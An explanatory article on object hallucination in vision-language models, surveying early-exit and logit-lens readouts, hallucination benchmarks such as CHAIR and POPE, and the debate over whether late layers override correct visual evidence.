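# Late-layer surges that override visual evidence in vision-language models, and the early-exit readouts that reveal them

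## How vision-language models choose words, and how their intermediate layers are read

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph and a request such as "Describe this image", it writes an answer one word at a time, as any language model does. Sometimes the answer names an object that is not in the photograph, an error researchers call object hallucination.

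Since about 2024, several groups have looked for the origin of such errors inside the models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and a short calculation can convert its internal state after any layer into word probabilities, as though the model had stopped there. When the model hallucinates a word, the middle and later layers often give a higher probability to a word that fits the image, and the wrong word overtakes it only in the last few layers. Some researchers conclude that the late layers override correct visual evidence with what the model has learned to expect from text. Others regard late changes as an ordinary part of producing any word, right or wrong, and still others trace the error to earlier layers. The disagreement depends on details of how these models work and what the calculation measures.

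### From image to visual tokens

The language models discussed here are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted into vectors of the same kind before the transformer can process it. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder extracts features from the image, a connector converts them into the language model's format, and a pretrained language model processes the result together with the text.

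The connector can be as simple as a single trained matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that used one. Its vision encoder came from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions, and produced a grid of feature vectors. LLaVA multiplied each feature vector by the matrix to get a visual token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors.

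Much of the evidence about late layers comes from the 7-billion-parameter version of its successor, LLaVA-1.5. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts each image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 576 visual tokens. Other designs use far fewer tokens. MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023, passes only 32 per image to its language model.

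From here on, the language model treats the image much as it treats text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes visual tokens as behaving like additional context tokens, with no change needed to the transformer itself. A prompt to LLaVA-1.5 is a sequence of several hundred vectors, most of which come from the image.

The language model inside LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna, had already learned from a vast amount of text before it received any image. Liu and colleagues then trained the connector on 558,000 image-caption pairs and tuned the model on 665,000 further examples, which took only about a day on eight processors. Such brief training probably did not displace the habits learned from text. A model's language prior is the answer it would tend to give from those habits and from stored knowledge, without consulting the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian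 and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a blue banana, for which a model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family of open models in which the connector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. The models also add features from three depths of the vision encoder to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, so image information enters at several points instead of one. The designers first train only the connector, then train all parts jointly on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed image and text data. No new image features enter near the end of the stack, so the late layers serve the same function as in LLaVA-1.5. Experiments on LLaVA-1.5 cannot settle whether so much more joint training changes how the late layers perform that function.

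### How the layers build up the next word

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, and the larger open models in this literature have up to 80. After each layer the transformer holds one vector for every position in the sequence, the hidden state of that position. A layer does not compute a fresh hidden state from nothing. It adds to the old one:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

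Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at one position after layer $l$. The attention block takes a weighted combination of information from this and earlier positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. This sum is called the residual stream, a term researchers usually take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

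To choose the next word, the model uses the hidden state at the last position of the sequence. This position starts out as a text token, such as the end of the question or the latest word of a half-written caption, so any information it holds about the picture has come through attention, either directly from the visual tokens or through other text positions. After the final layer, the model normalises the hidden state to a standard scale and multiplies it by a large matrix called the output head. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

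The model picks a word, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and starts again. A wrong word therefore becomes part of the input for every later word.

### Reading a layer before the last

Nothing in the arithmetic restricts the output head to the final layer. Hidden states have the same length throughout the stack, so one can apply the head to any of them:

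$$p_l(w) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l))_w$$

The researcher runs the model as usual, saves the hidden state $h_l$ after layer $l$, and applies the model's own final normalisation (Norm) and output head (W) to it, both unaltered. A softmax then gives a probability $p_l(w)$ for every word $w$. Repeating this at each layer produces a curve for each word of interest. By construction, the curve's value at the last layer is the probability the model used. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the method as showing which answer the model would prefer "if decoding stopped at layer ℓ". The literature calls the result a logit lens or an early-exit readout, and "intermediate readout" is a neutral name for both.

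Early exit began as a way to save computation. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* that a translation model uses as much computation on an easy phrase like "Thank you" as on a hard one. They attached an output classifier to every layer of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, and trained the classifiers together with the model. In one variant, the model emits a word as soon as the top probability at some layer passes a threshold. On a German-English benchmark, their approach matched a well-tuned standard model while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers.

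Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, extended the idea and made text generation up to three times faster. They tested three signals for deciding at which layer to stop: the gap between the two most probable words, the similarity of the hidden state to that of the previous layer, and the output of a small trained classifier. In a control experiment with an eight-layer model that summarised news articles, they stopped at the first layer whose top word matched the final layer's. This took an average of 1.53 layers per word and barely changed the quality of the summaries (38.24 against 38.32 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries). The later layers in that model therefore seldom had anything to correct. But unlike ordinary language models, it had been trained to predict the next word at every layer.

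The logit lens applies a model's own output head to its intermediate layers, without first training the model to stop early. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, which tested it on GPT-2. The earliest layers often produced gibberish. Later layers produced words of the right part of speech or register, then better candidates, and the distribution often came close to the final one well before the end of the 48 layers.

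A model could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, which would make every intermediate readout meaningless. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to its input, which tends to keep all the layers in one coordinate system, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few large ones. These are reasons to expect rough agreement between layers, but they don't guarantee it at any particular layer. nostalgebraist called the method a lens because it extracts one kind of information and leaves out whatever the hidden state holds in another form. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the readout of GPT-Neo-2.7B, another text-only model, was uninterpretable before layer 21.

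The same post records an early example of a word that ranks high only in the last layers. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeats the phrase "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but in the readout the word ranked low until the very last layers. The model had to copy a fairly rare word from earlier in the text, and the example involved no image or error.

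Work on hallucination has borrowed the term "early exit" for what is actually the logit lens method. *MLLM Can See?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) refers to an early-exit experiment and cites both Elbayad and Schuster, but it uses a logit lens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, applying the model's own final output head to intermediate layers that were not trained to produce words directly.

### Which position, and which spelling

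Researchers can take a readout at any position in the sequence, and the choice of position changes what it measures. Most studies of late layers read the last position, where the model produces its answer. Those readouts track the competition between candidate words but give little direct evidence about what the model represents at other positions. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that visual information in these models is spread across the many image positions. A readout at the last position can therefore show no trace of "blue" even when the image positions covering the banana strongly encode it.

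Jiang and colleagues read the image positions instead. For each of the 576 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they took the most probable word at every layer and compared it with the image patch at that position. In layers 5 to 18, the words had little to do with the patches. In layers 19 to 26, a patch showing part of an object gave a word for that object. This match is more surprising than the success at the last position, because the model is never trained to produce words at image positions. For the same reason, a mismatch at these positions proves less, and the layers below 19 may well carry visual information that the output head cannot translate.

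The vocabulary has separate tokens for "blue", "Blue" and "blue" with a space in front, so a study that tracks only one of them can miss a word that ranks highest in another form. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues track six written forms of each answer and keep the highest logit. Jiang and colleagues, who study whole captions, use only the first token when an object's name takes several.

### An example with three words

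Suppose the image shows a blue umbrella, the caption so far reads "The umbrella is", and the vocabulary has three words: "blue", "green" and "a". The numbers below are invented, but the pattern resembles one that Wang and colleagues plotted for a real caption, in which "green" overtook "blue" near the final layer.

| Readout after | Logits (blue, green, a) | P(blue) | P(green) | P(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
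| Layer 20 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Layer 28 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Last layer | 6, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | less than 0.01 |

For layer 20, e raised to the powers 4, 2 and 1 gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. These sum to 64.7, and 54.6 divided by 64.7 is 0.84.

The sharp rise of "green" over the last few layers is a late surge. This surge is also a late override, because "green" is wrong and replaces a correct word that was leading. A late surge is not an override when the word is correct, as "plasma" was in GPT-2.

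The logit for "blue", the right colour, rose at every step, from 4 to 5 to 6. "Blue" still lost because the logit for "green" rose faster, by 2 and then by 3. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a word's probability can fall while its own logit rises. A falling probability therefore does not by itself mean that the late layers removed any evidence, but anyone who looks only at the probabilities will conclude that the model had the right colour and then lost it.

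Changes in a single logit can also mislead. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from each of the final scores, to give 3, 4 and −1, leaves every probability unchanged. The logit of "blue" would then fall from 5 at layer 28 to 3 at the end, as if something had pushed the word down, even though the model's output would be the same. The readout does show how the gap between the two words changed, from 2 in favour of "blue" to 1 in favour of "green". Finding out whether the visual evidence is still present in the hidden state takes other methods, such as altering the internal activations and observing whether the answer changes.

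The scale of the logits also affects the probabilities read from a layer. Doubling the logits at layer 20 to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the words in the same order but raises the probability of "blue" from 0.84 to 0.98. Normalisation is partly meant to limit such differences in scale. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues include the final normalisation in their formula, but Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues leave it out of theirs, so the heights of two published curves are not always comparable, even for the same model.

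### Measuring object hallucination

Researchers test claims about hallucination by counting hallucinations, most often with one of two measures. Both are based on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which scores free-form captions. A program finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to the 80 categories ("player" counts as "person") and checks them against the objects that annotators marked in the image or mentioned in captions of their own. CHAIR has two versions:

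$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture without a bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is absent from the picture, so the per-object score is 0.33. The per-caption score is 1.00, since the only caption contains an error. Lower scores are better in both versions.

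Rohrbach and colleagues also gave early evidence for the role of language priors. They trained one model to predict object words from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistakes as the captioning systems. When a system described a plate of broccoli as having "a fork", the text-only model ranked "fork" first, and the image-only model did not suggest it. The systems that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to the text-only model's. These systems predate transformer-based vision-language models, so the result shows that the problem is old but not how it arises in newer models.

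CHAIR scores depend on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the original LLaVA first to "Generate a short caption of the image" and then to "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A technique that only shortens a model's captions can therefore appear to make the model more accurate. This matters for decoding methods that mix earlier readouts into the final scores and report their gains in CHAIR.

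Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It uses yes/no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen by one of three methods: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The last method, called adversarial, is usually the hardest, since a plate in the picture can mislead a model into reporting a fork that isn't there. The standard version has 500 images and 3,000 questions for each method.

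The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA came close to this on the random questions. It answered "yes" 95% of the time, with an F1 of 68.7% and an accuracy of only 54.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute this bias toward "yes" to a lack of yes/no questions with short answers in LLaVA's training data, and added such data for LLaVA-1.5.

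Some of POPE's official answers have since been found to be wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the official "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Neuhaus and Hein then scored 17 open models on both sets of labels. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 on the old labels but ranked tenth on the new ones. All 17 models had scored within 4.4 points of each other on the old labels, and many models already answer more than 90% of both "yes" and "no" questions correctly. An improvement of one or two F1 points on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a method has made a model more faithful to its images.

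The two measures also differ in which words compete at the last position. In a caption, the competitors are object or colour words, such as "umbrella" and "bird". On a POPE question, they are "yes" and "no", and the prompt already names the object. Late surges of "yes" and "bird" look similar when plotted, but the model may well produce them through different mechanisms.

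## The view that late layers overwrite what the model saw

Several research groups hold that late layers override correct visual evidence. If they are right, many hallucinations will persist even with better vision encoders, because the model already contains the correct information. The idea has a precedent in text-only models.

### Overthinking in text-only models

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how language models respond to misleading examples in a prompt. Their prompts contained up to 40 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new item to classify. In one version all the labels were correct, and in another they were consistently wrong, so every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Language models tend to continue the pattern in a prompt, and accuracy fell when the labels were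 wrong.

To find where in the model this happens, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 11 models and measured accuracy after every layer on 14 datasets. In the early layers, accuracy hardly depended on whether the labels were right. From what they call the critical layer onward, it kept rising after correct labels but fell after wrong ones. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy after wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it after correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. They say a model "overthinks" if it would do better by stopping early. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, behaved the same way. After wrong labels, its readout at layer 19 was more accurate than its final output on all 14 datasets.

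Halawi and colleagues also looked for the components responsible. An attention block consists of several parallel heads. In GPT-J, switching off only the late heads helped almost as much as switching off the late layers entirely (47.6%), while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks did almost nothing (38.0%). Some of the late heads attended to the labels of earlier examples that resembled the new item and raised the probability of those labels. Disabling the five heads that best fit this description, about 1% of the total, shrank the accuracy gap between correct and wrong prompts by 38.9% on average. Disabling five random heads barely helped. So in this setting, identifiable late components cause part of the error.

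The parallel with images is imperfect, though, because the late heads here copied the false information from the prompt. A language prior is stored in the model's weights, so a late override in a vision-language model would need some other mechanism. Halawi and colleagues were also surprised that stopping at the critical layer improved results on a majority of datasets even when every label in the prompt was correct, so late layers can evidently reduce accuracy without misleading information. The researchers suspect a mismatch between what the models learned in training and the classification task.

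### Probes for objects the model had made up

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments to learn whether a hallucinating vision-language model never recognises what is in the image, or recognises it and then loses that information. They later used the results to build a decoding method called DeCo.

The first experiment used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states to find out whether those states contain a particular piece of information. Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA an image, asked it to describe the image, and started its answer with "The image contains" and the name of an object. They took the hidden state at the last position after each of the 32 layers and trained one probe per layer to tell whether the object was in the image. The training data were 1,200 balanced pairs of present and absent objects from MSCOCO. For the test, they had LLaVA-1.5 describe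 the 1,004 annotated images in AMBER, a separate dataset, and extracted every object it named, whether or not the object was there.

The best of the 32 probes was highly accurate on real objects and, from the model's hidden state, correctly classified about 80% of the hallucinated ones as absent. A probe that classified every object as absent would score 100% on hallucinated objects, so the 80% is informative only because the same probe also did well on real ones. Accuracy was higher in the earlier layers and declined gradually towards the last. It also rose for absent objects when Wang and colleagues replaced a version of LLaVA trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels with the standard, higher-resolution version. This is some evidence that the probes were using information from the image, although the language models in the two versions also had different weights.

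The probe reads the hidden state after the object's name has entered the input, but the model chooses the name one position earlier. Attention can compare "car" with the image once the word is in the text, but it has no particular object to check while the caption still ends in "there is a". The experiment therefore shows that the model's hidden states can register a mismatch between a given word and the image. It is weaker evidence of what they contained when the model picked the wrong word.

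Halawi and colleagues raise a more general problem with probes. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a trained classifier may extract an answer that the model never uses, so they consider a successful probe "often a low bar to clear". They think a logit lens shows more, because it reads a hidden state along the directions that the model's own output head uses. Wang and colleagues read hidden states this way in their second experiment.

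### Right and wrong words, layer by layer

They drew 500 images at random from MSCOCO, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe them, and listed every object it mentioned that was not in the picture. They then cut each description off just before the wrong word. If the model had written "Additionally, there is a car" about a picture without a car, the new input was the image and the words "Additionally, there is a". They ran the model on this input and read the next-word probabilities after each layer.

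To limit the number of words to follow, Wang and colleagues considered only a shortlist, the most probable words in the final layer that together account for 90% of the probability. They kept a case if at least one word on the shortlist was correct for the image. Then they looked for layers at which

$$p_i(x_a) - p_i(x_h) \ge \text{threshold}$$

Here $p_i$ is the readout after layer $i$, $x_a$ is a correct word from the shortlist, and $x_h$ is the hallucinated word with the highest probability in the final layer. The threshold is a fixed margin between 0 and 1.

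Correct words had such a lead mostly between layers 20 and 28. They may not have been the most probable words overall, because the condition compares each with only one other word.

The steep fall that follows is clearest in the caption mentioned earlier, in which "green" overtook "blue". Correct words such as "people", "umbrella" and "blue" had high probabilities from layer 18 onwards, while the wrong words "bird" and "green" became prominent only around layer 30. From that layer on, "umbrella" and "blue" dropped sharply and finished below the wrong words. This is what most people mean by late layers overriding the image. But every case in the sample ended in an error, so any correct word that led at layer 25 must have lost its lead by layer 32. The experiment can show where the change happens in these failures, but not how often such changes happen in general.

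Wang and colleagues also measured how often the intermediate layers gave the highest probability to the correct word. For each case, they took the shortlisted word with the highest probability anywhere in layers 20 to 28. This word was correct in 61.69% of cases, and in 71.14% when they extended the range down to layer 15. These layers clearly hold useful information about the image, but their most probable word was still wrong in about three or four cases out of ten, even though the researchers had used the final layer to draw up the shortlist.

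### The 91% figure and its missing counterpart

Wang and colleagues considered whether the image itself or the language model's stored knowledge lowers the probability of the correct word. They removed the image, kept the text, and drew up a new shortlist of likely next words. The leading hallucinated word was on it in 91.05% of cases. They concluded that the model tends towards the same wrong words even without visual information, and that its stored knowledge may lower the probability of the right ones.

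Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) ran a related test in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They took captions with hallucinated objects from three vision-language models, removed the image and kept only the text before the wrong word. In a substantial proportion of cases, the model wrote the same wrong object again, a tendency they call "text inertia". Their criterion is stricter because the model had to produce the word, not just rank it among the likely ones.

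Both tests covered only hallucinated objects, and the 91.05% is hard to interpret without the same rate for correct ones. After "Additionally, there is a", a shortlist that covers 90% of the probability could easily contain dozens of common nouns, including many of the objects in the picture. The text also carries visual information, because the model had the image available when it wrote the earlier part of the caption. If it has already mentioned a kitchen, "oven" and "microwave" are both likely continuations, whichever is in the picture.

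If correct words also made the no-image shortlist 90% of the time, the result would show that objects in everyday photographs are easy to guess from a half-written caption, but it would not explain why the wrong object won. A rate of 40% would strongly support the override view, since the language prior would then favour the wrong words in particular. Even so, being on the shortlist is a poor guide to a word's rank, because a word with a probability of 1% can be on it.

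The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images and then measured how much each word's probability changed when they buried the image in noise:

$$d = \frac{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{\max(p_{\text{clean}},\, p_{\text{noisy}})}$$

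Shen and colleagues count a word as insensitive to the image if its $d$ is between −0.25 and 0.25. For example, a word whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 has a $d$ of 0.125. Most of the hallucinated objects fell into this group, as the override view would predict, but so did most of the real objects. The matching rate for correct words in the test by Wang and colleagues may therefore be high too, though the two measures differ and the noise left a faint trace of the image.

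*Revisit What You See* (2025) defines a measure that would settle the matter more directly. It takes the highest probability of any object that is in the image, subtracts the highest probability of any object that is not, and computes this gap twice, with and without the image:

$$\Delta = (m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{absent}})_{\text{with image}} - (m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{absent}})_{\text{without image}}$$

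A positive $\Delta$ means the image shifts the balance towards objects that are really there. The original definition uses the final layer, but computing $\Delta$ at every layer would show whether the benefit of the image shrinks near the end, as the override view predicts.

### Surges on questions about colour and number

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMO*, use the word "overthink" for vision-language models as well. They wrote questions about the colour, number and direction of objects in MSCOCO photographs and gave them to MiniGPT-4. They collected 100 hallucinations from its answers and tracked the probability of the correct word through the layers.

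In one example, the photograph shows two people skiing, and the question is how many people there are. The probability of "two" rises steadily until it dominates the readout, then falls in the later layers, and by the last layer "two" is no longer the most likely answer. Wang, Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in 75% of the 100 cases. They hypothesise that hallucinations arise as "localized surges at the later layers", which suppress visual information already in the distribution. They also conclude that further work on merging image and text is unnecessary because the models already extract detailed visual information well.

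This extends the evidence beyond object names to counts and colours, and to a model with a different connector from LLaVA's. It also leaves a quarter of the hallucinations unexplained, which makes the practical conclusion too strong. If the correct word was never the top candidate in those 25 cases, better visual processing might be what would fix them. The 75% is hard to compare with other results because Wang, Gu and colleagues give no numerical criterion for how high the correct word must rise or how late it must fall. They also did not examine any questions that MiniGPT-4 answered correctly. But their decoding method treats an abrupt reversal in the readouts as a warning sign, whatever word is involved, which relies on such reversals being rarer when the model is right.

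### Comparing each layer with and without the image

Removing the image only at the output, as in the 91% test, cannot show where in the stack the language prior takes effect. Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations*, therefore made the comparison at every layer. They ran the model twice, once with the image and once with the text alone, took a readout after each layer of both runs, and measured how far apart the two distributions were. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

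$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

where $P$ is the readout with the image, $Q$ the readout without it, and $M$ the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. If the image raises "motorcycle" from 0.2 to 0.8 and "truck" takes the rest of the probability in both runs, the divergence is about 0.28.

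Zhou and colleagues noticed that this divergence tended to rise and fall with the probability of the correct word. They inferred that the layer with the greatest divergence holds the most visual information, and their decoding method, EVA, uses that layer. Their main example is a caption in which "motorcycle" is correct. At one position, the divergence and the probability of "motorcycle" both jump at layer 21 and drop at layer 31. At layer 31, the probability of "and" rises both with and without the image. Zhou and colleagues label "and" a hallucinated word and conclude that it comes from prior knowledge and suppresses "motorcycle".

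The timing fits the override view, but "and" is an odd example of a hallucination because it names nothing and so cannot be false of the image. A caption that had reached "a black" might continue with "and white motorcycle" and be just as accurate. The word that rose at layer 31 continues the sentence in a different way, and since it is one of the most common words in English, it is unsurprisingly likely given the text alone.

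There is evidence that this happens regularly. In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used 500 MSCOCO images to track how three groups of words ranked across the layers: correct words that the model wrote, hallucinated words that it wrote, and words for visible things that it left out. Content words ranked highest in the second-to-last layer or a few layers earlier, while the final layer favoured function words such as "this" and "a". These content words included hallucinated ones, so the drop at the end does not seem to be specific to words that fit the image.

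Li, Shi and colleagues interpret their results as support for the influence of language priors. Words for things that were visible but never mentioned had an average rank of about 5,000 in a vocabulary of 32,000, and the researchers infer from this that the models perceive more than they express. A model is very unlikely to write a word at rank 5,000, but the average covers every position in the caption, including the many where no noun would fit.

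In the second example from Zhou and colleagues, the model writes a real hallucination, "truck", later in the caption. The divergence and the probability of "motorcycle" start to rise at layer 22, peak at layer 23 and collapse at layer 24, just as "truck" reaches its own peak. "Truck" then slowly declines. Here a wrong object does override a right one, and the text alone also favours the wrong one. But this is not a late surge, because the models in this study have 32 layers and the change comes eight layers before the end, in the range where Wang and colleagues found correct words in the lead.

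The Jensen-Shannon divergence also doesn't show whether the image raised or lowered a word's probability. If the image lowered "motorcycle" from 0.8 to 0.2, the result would again be 0.28. A high value shows that the image makes a difference at that layer, possibly for the worse. One safeguard is to compare inputs where the image should matter with inputs where it should not. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) does this, measuring the distance between the hidden states themselves with and without the image. It reports a specific layer at which the two groups of inputs separate, and interprets this layer as the point where the model begins to use visual information. This supports the assumption that differences between the two runs track real use of the image, but it does not show whether later layers undo that use.

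Zhou and colleagues also repeated the 500-image experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the layer that DeCo would select, they found 157 cases in which a correct word beat the hallucinated one. When they subtracted the no-image logits from the logits with the image at their own chosen layer, the number rose to 170. This increase of about 8% is consistent with the idea that text alone favours the wrong words, but part of it may come from the difference in layers. They give these counts without the total number of hallucinations, so the share of errors in which a correct word had been ahead is unknown.

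### An analysis that includes correct answers

*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent statement of the override view, compares correct answers with errors, which the other studies do not. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 of POPE's adversarial yes/no questions. For the 40 it answered correctly, the probability of the right answer stayed high throughout the later layers. For the 10 it got wrong, a small sample, that probability began high and drifted down.

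Guo and colleagues then measured how much each of the model's components contributed to the movement. They took a readout before and after each attention and feed-forward block, and recorded how far the block moved the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. Positive numbers indicate movement towards the right answer.

| Average contribution | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
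| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Attention favoured the right answer in both groups. The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 helped in the correct cases and hurt in the wrong ones, and Guo and colleagues identify them as the source of the language priors that override visual evidence. Some difference between the groups is inevitable, because the contributions add up to the final gap between the two answers, and that gap determines whether the answer is right. The result is still informative because the feed-forward blocks account for most of the difference.

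The table contains another result, which Guo and colleagues do not discuss. In the correct cases, the feed-forward blocks contributed +8.4 in layers 16 to 22 but only +1.7 overall, so those in the remaining layers must have contributed −6.7. In the wrong cases, the same subtraction gives +1.5. The largest movement against the right answer in the whole analysis therefore occurred on questions the model got right. Evidently, parts of the network can push against a correct answer without causing an error.

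It is also unclear why the contribution of layers 16 to 22 should count as a language prior. Those layers strongly supported the right answer in 40 of 50 cases, and the analysis included no run without the image to show which answer the model would favour from the text alone.

### From speculation to a causal claim

Probes, readouts and comparisons with the image removed together make a reasonable case that LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 often hold usable evidence for the right word when they write a wrong one. The evidence that the language prior then suppresses the right word is weaker, yet papers have stated this claim more confidently over time. In 2024, Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they "speculate" that strong knowledge priors are the cause. A year later, Zhou and colleagues cited that work as having revealed that prior knowledge significantly suppresses visual information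 in deep layers, and built their own work on that claim.

Proponents of this view also disagree about which model components are responsible. In an appendix, Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that hallucinations ultimately come from information lost in attention, because a few positions have to summarise a long sequence of visual tokens. Guo and colleagues find attention reliable and blame the feed-forward blocks. In text-only experiments, Halawi and colleagues found that late attention heads caused the damage and late feed-forward blocks were nearly harmless. The proposed layers also differ, from 16 to 22 in one study to 30 and beyond in another, although models may well fail at different layers when answering yes/no questions and when writing captions.

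These authors infer more than any single curve shows. They claim that before a hallucination, the intermediate layers already encode what is in the image well enough to favour a correct word. Expectations learned from text, or the language prior, then suppress that word in later layers and promote a wrong one. On this view, the suppression causes the error, and the model would have written a correct word without the language prior.

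## The view that late changes are a normal part of computation

Other researchers see late changes in the top-ranked word as routine. They think late layers keep revising predictions, usually for the better, and that a surge is no special sign of hallucination. One influential method for text-only models is based on the opposite of the override view. It treats the late layers as the place where facts enter a prediction, and subtracts the predictions of earlier layers.

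### Late layers as a source of facts

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) worked with LLaMA, a family of text-only models from the same year. They give the example of a question whose correct answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State. The better-known "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence. The probability of "Olympia" rises only in the higher layers, which they take as a sign that those layers add factual knowledge.

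Their method, DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"), rewards words that gain probability between an earlier layer and the last one:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log \frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}$$

Here $q_N$ is the final distribution and $q_M$ is the intermediate readout after an earlier layer $M$. At each generation step, DoLa chooses as $M$ the candidate layer whose readout has the greatest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final distribution. It drops any word with less than a tenth of the top word's final probability, then applies a softmax to the scores of the rest. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" goes from 0.50 at layer $M$ to 0.45 in the final distribution, and that of "Olympia" goes from 0.10 to 0.40. The ratios $q_N/q_M$ are 0.9 and 4, which rescale to probabilities of 0.18 for "Seattle" and 0.82 for "Olympia".

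The same rule gives a bad result for the blue umbrella in the earlier example. After layer 28, "blue" fell from 0.72 to 0.27 and "green" rose from 0.27 to 0.73. DoLa would raise "green" further, to 0.88. Someone who holds the override view would instead give more weight to layer 28.

Chuang and colleagues also measured when the readouts of LLaMA-7B stop changing. In the sentence "Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986", the readouts for the name and the year still differed greatly from the final output in the higher layers. The readouts for "was", "the" and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. The researchers then ran the model on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names and recorded, for each token, which even-numbered earlier layer differed most from the last. That layer was the 20th or later for 59% of tokens in names,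 compared with 22% of other tokens. For a quarter of the name tokens, it was layer 30, two layers before the end.

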